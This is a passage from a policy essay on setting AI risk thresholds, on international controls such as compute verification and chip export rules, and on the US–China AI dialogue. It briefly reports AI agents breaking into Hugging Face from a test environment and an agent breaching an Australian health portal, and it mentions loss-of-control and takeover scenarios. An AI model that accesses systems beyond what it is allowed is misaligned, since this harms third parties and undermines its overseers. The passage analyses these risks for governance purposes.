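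It isn't clear that this approach would work for AI. At the AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers and people from nuclear power and aviation. An OECD.AI post about the meeting, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants saw two obstacles: there are few past AI incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to list. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, which is a good reason to start early. But nuclear engineers could list a reactor's parts and estimate how often each would fail, and nobody can do the same for a language model yet.

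### Why a risk threshold should inform decisions before it makes them

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. They also let a developer compare dangers in the same unit. Without such thresholds, a company might spend $100 million to prevent 0.1 expected deaths from cyberattacks and nothing to prevent five expected deaths from biological weapons. (Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill.) Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after building a model, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

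The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure, so neither has all the information. A strict limit also rewards a company for producing a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend this order:

1. Define a risk threshold.
2. Model the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
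3. Work out which level of ability would push the risk over the limit, given the safeguards, and make that the capability threshold.
4. Rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model.

They would also let the risk threshold influence individual decisions, but not settle them. A developer that exceeded it might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. If risk estimates improve, the threshold could have more influence on these decisions.

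This order still depends on the unreliable estimate but moves it to an earlier stage, where a mistake is harder to see because it is built into the capability threshold. The earlier stage is a better place for it, though, because experts can take a year over the estimate and argue about it in public, whereas a company about to launch a product may have only a week to make it and may strongly prefer one answer.

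### A worked example

Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths a year. The government allows a new model to add at most one more expected death a year. These figures are invented, but the multipliers in the table are the estimate and interval from the laboratory trial with novices described earlier. For the moment, the example assumes that AI changes the probability of an attack by the same factor as it changed novices' success in the laboratory.

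| Multiplier | Yearly probability of an attack | Expected deaths a year | Change because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.074% | 7.4 | 2.6 fewer |
| 1.4 | 0.14% | 14 | 4 more |
| 2.62 | 0.262% | 26.2 | 16.2 more |

The best estimate is over the limit, but the interval runs from lives saved to 16 times the limit, so officials can't tell whether the model complies. The developer can release it if the regulator must prove that it breaks the limit, but not if the developer must prove that it complies. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety for severe and irreversible harms, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

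A better trial would help, but it would have to be much larger. To stay within one added death, the multiplier can be no higher than 1.1. If AI made no difference, and uncertainty shrank in the usual way as the trial grew, researchers would need about 44 times as many participants, or roughly 6,700 people, to get the top of the interval down to 1.1.

Even that trial wouldn't measure the probability of an attack, because an attack takes more than laboratory skill. Somebody has to want to kill people, obtain what they need without being caught, and use the result. If laboratory skill isn't what stops most attackers, a 40% improvement in it will hardly change the risk. But if AI multiplied the chance of success at each of five separate stages by 1.4, the overall chance of success would be about 5.4 times as high. AI might also persuade more people to try.

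The result depends just as much on the baseline probability, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. With the same multiplier of 1.4, a baseline of 0.01% gives 0.4 added deaths, which is within the limit, and a baseline of 1% gives 40.

### What experts think of risk thresholds

In late 2024, the OECD, GovAI and the University of Oxford surveyed experts about various kinds of AI thresholds. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. A separate public consultation drew 45 people.

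| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
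| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts thus wanted risk thresholds while doubting that anyone could apply them. The average score was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Experts supported using risk thresholds in release decisions more than using them to set capability thresholds, the reverse of the priority that Koessler and colleagues suggest. Private-sector participants gave an average score of −0.08 to deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, against 0.70 for everyone else. Their reluctance matters because companies would have to do this work, although only about a fifth of participants came from the private sector.

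No single method for choosing the number was the favourite either. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. Copying the level of risk that people accept in daily activities, such as driving, scored −0.02.

Schuett and colleagues never asked experts whether thresholds were a good idea, so their survey can't show that experts support thresholds in general. They admit that their questions may have implied that thresholds were a good idea. Schuett also helped write the GovAI paper and the Oxford proposal below, so the three are not independent evidence for the same approach.

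### Risk tiers

A single limit divides models into acceptable and unacceptable, which is crude when the risk estimate is uncertain. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several bands of expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance. The proposal came out of an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its example tiers are acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. A 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and should not deploy it if no safeguard could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

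Caputo and colleagues would set the level of tolerable risk in numbers where there is enough data. They think cybersecurity is a good candidate because organisations already report attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. For dangers such as loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary too much to measure, developers would write out representative scenarios and count one that occurs only in part as a lower tier. Where scenarios don't work either, developers would use capability tests.

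Tiers make the response more gradual without improving the estimate. If the boundaries in the worked example were at 1, 5 and 15 added deaths a year, the interval would span all four tiers. The proposal helps more with the combined risk from many models, which a limit on each model doesn't address. If ten developers each release a model that adds one expected death, all ten comply with the limit, but their models together add ten expected deaths. Caputo and colleagues want developers to use comparable methods so that a government can add up the total. They leave open how society should choose the boundaries and observe that, without regulation, the companies are choosing them.

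### Modelling the path from ability to harm

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend using Bayesian networks to make such estimates for cyberattacks. These networks are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

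In a small network with invented numbers, analysts think there is a 30% chance that a model can write working attacks unaided. If it can, they put the yearly chance of a major hospital attack at 20%, and if it can't, at 5%. The overall chance is 30% of 20% plus 70% of 5%, or 9.5%, just below a limit of 10%. A new test then leads them to raise their estimate that the model has this ability from 30% to 80%, which brings the overall chance to 17%, well over the limit. If hospitals then repair their software fast enough to cut the chance of an attack with a capable model from 20% to 8%, the overall chance falls to 7.4%.

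A capability test would have detected only the change in the model. The network also includes the hospitals' defences, and officials can use it to see which safeguard would reduce the risk most. Engineers have used such networks for ship collisions and chemical accidents, which are also rare. The Berkeley paper applies the approach to phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) but doesn't propose a limit of its own.

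Reliable numbers for the network are hard to get. Data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports because they sell protection against them. Someone also has to keep the network up to date. Jackson and colleagues say that even with perfect data, deciding which risk is intolerable would be a "societal, not statistical, challenge".

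Several of the same researchers then helped to run a workshop for 22 experts, which led to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The paper lists problems that affect every method of this kind:

- Test scores show that a model has an ability, not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident records seldom mention whether AI played a part.
- Most risk models assume that the steps of an attack are independent. If three steps each have a 10% chance of success, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. But if a group that is good enough for one step is good enough for all of them, it succeeds 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 such pairs to worry about.
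- Most risk models describe attackers and defenders at one moment, although both keep adapting.
- Experts who know both AI and the danger in question are rare. Some researchers have asked language models to stand in for them, which means relying on AI to judge the risks of AI.
- Nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe against past catastrophes that never happened.

Incomplete coverage is the most serious problem for a legal limit. Analysts can model only some of the ways things might go wrong, so their totals tend to be too low. A regulator enforcing a limit needs to know how bad the risk could be, which can't be determined from a figure that leaves out unknown dangers. The same figure may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. Two risk models might put yearly damage at $100 million and $2 billion but agree that faster software repairs would help more than better filters, and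 Jackson and colleagues consider that kind of agreement valuable. Comparing safeguards is probably the best use of such models for now.

### How laws fix the number

American frontier laws and bills contain numbers too, but they are only half of a risk threshold.

| Source | Size of harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage | No figure |
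| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable, material" |
| xAI's safety framework | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| British nuclear limits | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |

The two American measures define how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely such an event is allowed to be. One developer could treat the risk as material at a 1 in 100 chance and another at a 1 in a million chance, so the thresholds in their safety plans would differ by a factor of 10,000. Legislators understandably left out a probability, because no court could check one, but this leaves the developer to choose how much risk the public bears.

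The FRONTIER Act narrows the definition in other ways. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the harm must come from a model providing weapons help that people couldn't get from public sources, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The first condition builds marginal risk into the law because it excludes help that is already publicly available.

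Under the bill, by contrast, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. This approach avoids an arbitrary limit and accounts for the benefits lost by refusing a useful model, but it could permit very large risks. In the earlier example, a developer runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and could halve that risk with a $1 billion safeguard. If its model should bring $100 billion in benefits, ten times the expected damage, the developer could pass without the safeguard. The British nuclear principle would require the safeguard, and no benefit could justify a risk above the upper limit.

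Benefits are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company's revenue may not reflect a scientific advance, and Caputo and colleagues think comparing benefits with risks needs much more research. An optimistic forecast of benefits could therefore get a dangerous model approved. It would be safer to weigh the benefits once, when setting an upper limit on risk, and then hold every model to that limit.

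### Objections to fixing a number

One complaint is that the figures are arbitrary, and the limits used in other industries support it. Koessler and colleagues cite a study in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. The highest was the British limit for transporting dangerous goods, and the lowest was a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits can't both be correct. A cutoff at 50 deaths would also be arbitrary, because there is little difference between an AI disaster that kills 49 people and one that kills 50.

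Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and drivers are still safer with them. A rough number that everyone knows beforehand is more useful than the word "severe", which a company can interpret after seeing its results. The exact cut-off also matters less for planning than for compensation, because no forecaster can distinguish a risk of 49 deaths from one of 50. The objection is much stronger against an automatic ban, because a doubtful estimate that falls on the wrong side of an arbitrary line could cost a company billions.

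A limit on single incidents also ignores harm that adds up over many smaller ones. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 families, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to counting as a catastrophe. Two attacks that each killed 30 people wouldn't count either. The Berkeley paper makes a similar criticism of company thresholds, which tend to focus on spectacular new attacks and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary ones.

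Other laws cover fraud, and if a definition added up every small harm, every popular model would soon count as catastrophic. Still, a legislature could set a separate yearly limit for accumulated harm. Experts in the OECD survey strongly supported different risk thresholds for different kinds of harm, with an average score of 1.22. Frequent small harms are also much easier to count than rare disasters, so a numerical limit could work for them first.

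The moral objection to such rules is that they put a price on human life. Dividing $1 billion by 50 deaths gives $20 million per death, but that isn't really a price, because either kind of harm is enough on its own and a developer can't offset deaths with savings. The objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's balancing test, because somebody would have to weigh deaths against benefits. It also applies more strongly to the "reasonably practicable" principle. If a safeguard costs $40 million a year and prevents two expected deaths, a regulator who doesn't require it has decided that $20 million is too much to pay to save a life.

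Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, without telling anyone. A published figure at least lets people object to it. An upper limit that applies whatever the cost also restricts how far anyone can trade lives for money. Such a limit can't make the trade fair, because the people who might die in an attack are often not the ones who profit from the model. Regulators can partly allow for that. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

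## Deciding when national rules are not enough

A government can set a sensible limit on risk, enforce it well, and still leave its people exposed to models from countries with looser rules. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, companies often deploy AI systems outside the country where they built them, and the harm may happen in a third. But according to the same report, international rules limit what a state can decide for itself, leave less room to try out different laws, and can take a long time to negotiate.

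A government therefore needs a particular reason to seek them. The usual one is a strategic externality, where one state's AI development or rules affect the security or choices of other states and the first state doesn't bear the effect.

### Four effects on other states

Accidents and misuse can cross borders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company's test environment, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australian voters have no say in how American law regulates OpenAI's tests.

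A state can also put pressure on its rivals to cut safety work. A developer that is twelve months ahead can spend three months on extra tests and keep most of its lead, but one that is two months ahead would fall behind. President Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States led China by at least a year, which by this logic leaves plenty of time for testing. Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said at the same time that the country would not be slowing down. That gives its rivals little reason to slow down either.

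The spread of AI technology also affects other countries. If one state lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, every other state faces the consequences. Spread can also be beneficial. For example, a clinic in a poor country might get a free medical assistant. President Xi has offered developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

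Finally, AI can shift military power. A model that finds flaws in another country's air defences makes that country less secure even when the model works as intended. Better safety testing doesn't prevent this, and may make it worse by making the model more reliable as a weapon.

A government should decide which of these effects worries it before choosing a remedy. Even rivals have a reason to warn each other about accidents, because both sides lose from them. Agreement is much harder to reach over military advantage, because one state's gain is another's loss.

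### When a worthwhile rule isn't worth it for one state

Suppose a safety rule would cost a state $4 billion a year and prevent $8 billion of expected harm worldwide, a quarter of it within that state. The state would spend $4 billion to avoid $2 billion of harm, so it would reject the rule, even though the world as a whole would gain $4 billion net.

Reciprocity can make a rule worthwhile for a state that would lose by adopting it alone. If four states could each adopt the rule, and the harm from each state's developers fell equally on all four, each adoption would cost the adopting state $4 billion and save every state $2 billion. A state would lose $2 billion by acting alone but gain $4 billion if all four adopted the rule.

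| Other states that have the rule | Net result for a state that adopts it | Net result for a state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2 billion | 0 |
| One | 0 | $2 billion |
| Two | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Three | $4 billion | $6 billion |

Each state gains $4 billion if all four adopt the rule and nothing if none does. But whatever the others do, a state is $2 billion better off not adopting it, which makes this a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

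One solution is for the other states to impose trade restrictions on any defector. If these cost the defector $3 billion, adopting the rule would be the better choice. Another is for states to threaten to drop the rule as soon as any other state does. A defector would then gain $2 billion in the first year but lose $4 billion in every later year.

Both methods work only if the other states find out about a violation. If a state that secretly broke the rule had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion to deter it. A weak inspection system therefore needs harsh penalties, which states may be unwilling to impose on a powerful country.

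If $1 billion of the rule's cost is business lost to competing developers in unregulated states, that loss disappears once all four states have the rule, and each state gains $5 billion. But a state that then drops the rule can take business from the other three, so the temptation to drop it also grows.

Even so, a state that would suffer most of the harm itself should adopt the rule without waiting for other states. In the example, this applies to any state that expects more than half of the harm to occur at home. This matters for the United States, which has many of the leading developers and a great deal of infrastructure that their models could damage.

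### Nine policy areas and four factors

Real governments seldom have such figures. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a rougher test based on four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- Cross-border externalities: one country's AI harms or benefits people elsewhere.
- Regulatory arbitrage: companies move to avoid stricter rules.
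- Uneven governance capacity: some states can't test or supervise AI on their own.
- Interoperability: incompatible national standards divide markets or make safety measures less effective.

They applied the four factors to nine areas and found strong benefits from international action in five. The reasons in the table are inferences from these factors.

| Area | Benefit of international action | A likely reason |
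|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Strong | A customer turned away in one country can rent chips in another |
| Content provenance (showing where an image or text came from) | Strong | A label is useless if foreign software can't read it |
| Model evaluations | Strong | Few states can test frontier models, but all could use the results |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | The same model can fail in many countries |
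| Risk management protocols | Strong | A developer could follow one procedure instead of thirty |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | States have their own laws and disagree about what is private |
| Data provenance (records of where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | The records mainly serve national copyright and privacy law |
| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | A few states control the supply and can act without a wider agreement |
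| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | Most of the harm is local, and so is discrimination law |

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the research groups involved, suggests leaving the lower-scoring areas to national governments or lighter forms of cooperation. That fits the division described earlier between frontier rules and rules on uses. A country can deal with unfair hiring software by itself, but it can't monitor incidents in foreign laboratories.

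The scores show where cooperation would be useful, but they don't predict where states will agree to it. None of the four factors is specifically about military power, which helps explain why chip distribution ranks low here even though it has dominated relations between the US and China.

### What each instrument requires states to check

States have several instruments for acting together or influencing one another. A state's willingness to accept one depends largely on whether it can tell that others are complying.

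| Instrument | What other states must verify | Whether they can |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | That the same test gives the same result everywhere | Mostly, by repeating one another's tests |
| Certification of jurisdictions | That a state's regulator has enough power and staff, and uses them | Partly |
| Red lines | That a state isn't doing something forbidden, often in secret | Rarely, for military software |
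| Limits on development | How much computing each state uses, and for what | Large sites, yes; the work inside them, not reliably |
| Export controls | Who uses a chip after its sale | Partly, through records and inspections |

Shared standards are the easiest to agree on. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes common categories of AI risk, modelled on the seven-level scale that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear incidents. Each level on that scale is about ten times as severe as the one below. An AI version might put a brief website failure at level 1 and the shutdown of a hospital network at level 5, and require governments to notify one another of incidents at level 3 or above.

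*Position* (2026) warns that without common standards, one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk. A developer would then have to pay for separate assessments. But standards only help states that already want to be careful, and do nothing to stop a race.

Certifying countries' AI oversight would add a penalty for falling short. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that states create an International AI Organization to check whether each country's oversight of civilian AI meets agreed minimum standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Aviation has a similar system, in which an international body audits national aviation authorities and those authorities oversee the aircraft.

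The import ban would supply the $3 billion penalty in the earlier example, and inspectors would need to examine only a few dozen regulators. Enforcing the ban at the border would be harder, because a customs officer can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Most countries also seem unlikely to ban American or Chinese goods. Certification is more promising for keeping smaller states from becoming havens for careless developers.

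A red line forbids a particular act, such as launching a major military operation without human involvement, whatever its benefits. Compliance with that red line is hard to check. An inspector might establish that a drone has a button for human approval, but not whether the button does anything in wartime, and a software update could bypass it overnight. Even an honest army could comply in name only, for example by having an officer approve 300 targets an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. Red lines on visible acts, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, are much easier to check.

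### Checking a limit on development

Limits on development, such as a ceiling on training compute, would address a race most directly, but they also need the most verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on nuclear institutions, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, reports that international efforts on AI have so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and recommends a conditional safety treaty.

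*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 technical ways to monitor, verify or enforce such a limit. Large data centres are the easiest to find, because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Small ones are harder to find. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average, which could easily go unnoticed inside an ordinary data centre.

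Working out what a data centre is doing is harder still. In tests where nobody tried to hide anything, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If 1,000 large computing jobs included 20 training runs, and the software were right 95% of the time about training runs and other jobs alike, it would find 19 of the runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors could investigate all 68 cases in a friendly country, but a rival might see 49 false accusations as harassment or spying. A state could also disguise its training runs, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software would detect them.

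The most useful tool would be a secure meter on every chip to count the chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be in general use between about 2032 and 2034.

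He argues that meters don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA relies on the same principle when it puts seals on nuclear equipment. A state that breaks a seal can still misuse the equipment, but the other states know that something is wrong.

For now, states could verify a limit on the number or size of large data centres much better than a limit on training operations. No country even has an independent technical check on the compute its own developers declare. The time to introduce chip meters is also limited. Only a few companies and countries can make advanced chips today, and once more of them can, inspectors will find it harder to ensure that every chip has a meter.

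### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy that doesn't need a treaty. They argue that a great power might lose its ability to defend itself if a rival gained sole control of a superintelligence, so it would sabotage the rival's project first. It would start with espionage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if necessary.

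If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. The three call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already partly describes the great powers' position. They propose that states make it more stable by agreeing in advance which acts would provoke which response, and by building data centres away from cities. They also want to keep chips and model weights from terrorists, and to strengthen America's chip production.

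Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the other side succeeds, when the evidence is still uncertain. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, couldn't establish clearly whether AI had doubled the company's research speed, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less.

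Because of this uncertainty, a state might miss a secret project that was close to success, or start a war by attacking a data centre that was training a translation model. Sabotage might also only delay a project, since a developer can keep copies of its work and spread that work over many sites. If states believe that waiting makes sabotage harder, they have a reason to strike early.

The proposal is probably more convincing as a warning than as a policy. States that expect rivals to sabotage dangerous projects have a reason to make their own harmless projects easier to recognise, so deterrence would increase the need for inspections rather than replace them. The proposal also does not address ordinary accidents or dangerous models that anyone can already download.

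### Chip sales to China

The United States has relied on export controls partly because they don't need the target country's consent. In October 2022 it introduced controls on chips and equipment that could help China modernise its military, and a year later it extended them to less capable chips and more countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*).

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the company's H200 chip. Lau and colleagues report that some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

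The overseas rental of restricted chips to Chinese developers helped make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of American AI chips (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)).

The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

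An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of full speed, 750 of them would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 training operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore allows small projects but is too low for training a frontier model at one site. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten separate data centres, as long as the sites weren't linked. Those chips would be awkward to use for one big training run but would work well for serving customers.

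Compliance depends on paperwork. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and to treat missing information as a warning sign. A shell company that hides its Chinese owner could still pass those checks.

The legal basis is also open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say its export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services.

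The controls can improve safety. Fewer chips make it harder for a Chinese developer to build a dangerous model, and a longer American lead could give American developers more time to test their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

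But the same controls also serve rivalry with China. One way to tell whether their purpose is safety or rivalry is to ask whether Washington would relax them if China adopted strong safety rules, and nothing in the November rule suggests that it would. Whether a company needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters, regardless of how it tests its models. The new limit therefore applies to a Chinese laboratory however careful it is, and an American laboratory can qualify for an exemption in Singapore if it meets the reporting requirements, even if it is careless.

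If export controls were aimed mainly at safety, the United States could offer chips in return for inspections, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology. Congress may be moving the other way. Lau and colleagues describe a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. That would leave American negotiators with less to offer in return for inspections.

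The controls may also become less effective over time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right about the gap, the controls will matter for years. But if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, the United States will eventually lose some of its influence, and inspectors will have more factories to monitor.

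### The US–China dialogue

At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI risks. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due no later than November. The U.S. calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

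The White House announced the US-China channel for AI incidents without the details needed to make it work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

Experts told VOA what might trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's trigger would produce far fewer calls, but they might come too late to prevent the damage.

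Triolo also said that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in shows why, since OpenAI took about a week to link its own agents to it. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would have seen an attack from American computers. For that week, the US government could truthfully have said it knew nothing about the attack, but the Chinese government would probably have doubted it. A hotline would not have helped during that time, because the US government would have had no warning to pass on.

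In a speech in November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency). This would be a modest step towards shared standards, but a detailed test for hacking ability could also help the other side improve its cyber weapons.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person. This understanding is broader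 than the one President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which was about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

It is still a very weak red line. Neither government seems to have published a text that defines a "major" operation or provides for inspections. The red line is useful mostly because officials and officers on both sides can cite it as a principle when someone proposes handing such decisions to a machine.

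Wider agreement looks unlikely for now. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, that could set rules for AI (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran reports. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report in which Trump said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. Trump's two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules.

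The chip dispute continued during the talks. The November rule took effect on the day the leaders met, and *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls. Keeping the two subjects apart may have made it easier to agree on human control. It also meant the United States got no safety commitments in return for any access to chips. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

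### The case against international controls

The most practical objection is that diplomacy is too slow. OpenAI's models went from its High cyber level to its Critical one in about seven months, while arms treaties usually take years to negotiate and ratify. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer a network of governments, standards bodies and other groups to one central institution because they think only a network can keep up. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate this work.

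Networks suit shared tests and incident reports, where a state loses little if one partner drops out. They work less well for a limit on development, because a developer that stops training needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. An agreement can still be worthwhile if some states stay out. In the four-state example, three states that adopt the rule gain $2 billion each even if the fourth refuses. They would gain less, or even lose, if the fourth, not bound by the rule, built a more dangerous model.

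Opponents also argue that an agreement nobody can verify is worse than none, because careful states would keep to it while others cheated. This is a strong argument against a strict ceiling on training compute today, but it has little force against an incident channel. A government can check its own computers if it receives a false warning, and if others withhold warnings, it is no worse off than it would be without the channel.

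The objection about fairness is harder to answer. A ceiling on training compute would let the leading developers keep the models they already have and stop newcomers from building equally strong ones. The nuclear treaty has a similar flaw, since it recognises five states as nuclear powers and asks the rest to stay unarmed. Shared standards can also favour those already ahead, though less strongly. If certification cost $500,000, that would be 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 10% for one earning $5 million. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* warns that countries skilled at getting others to recognise their standards could gain disproportionate influence.

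*Position* recommends open standards, cheap ways to comply and public infrastructure for smaller firms and poorer countries. Those measures would help with standards, but a ceiling would need a larger concession from the leading states, such as sharing access to their most useful models or agreeing that the ceiling expires after two years unless the other members renew it. Trump has said he doesn't want to open up American technology to China, so such a bargain would probably have to start among allies.

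## Matching the control to the risk and deciding who imposes it

Whether a government acts alone or with allies, it has to choose a control and decide who imposes it. It should choose the lightest control that closes the gap it has found, and require stronger evidence before using a heavier one.

The lightest control that removes the gap can still be fairly strict. A 15-day reporting duty wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but an outside inspector with the power to halt a test might have. Shutting down all of OpenAI's products would also have stopped it, but millions of customers would have lost access.

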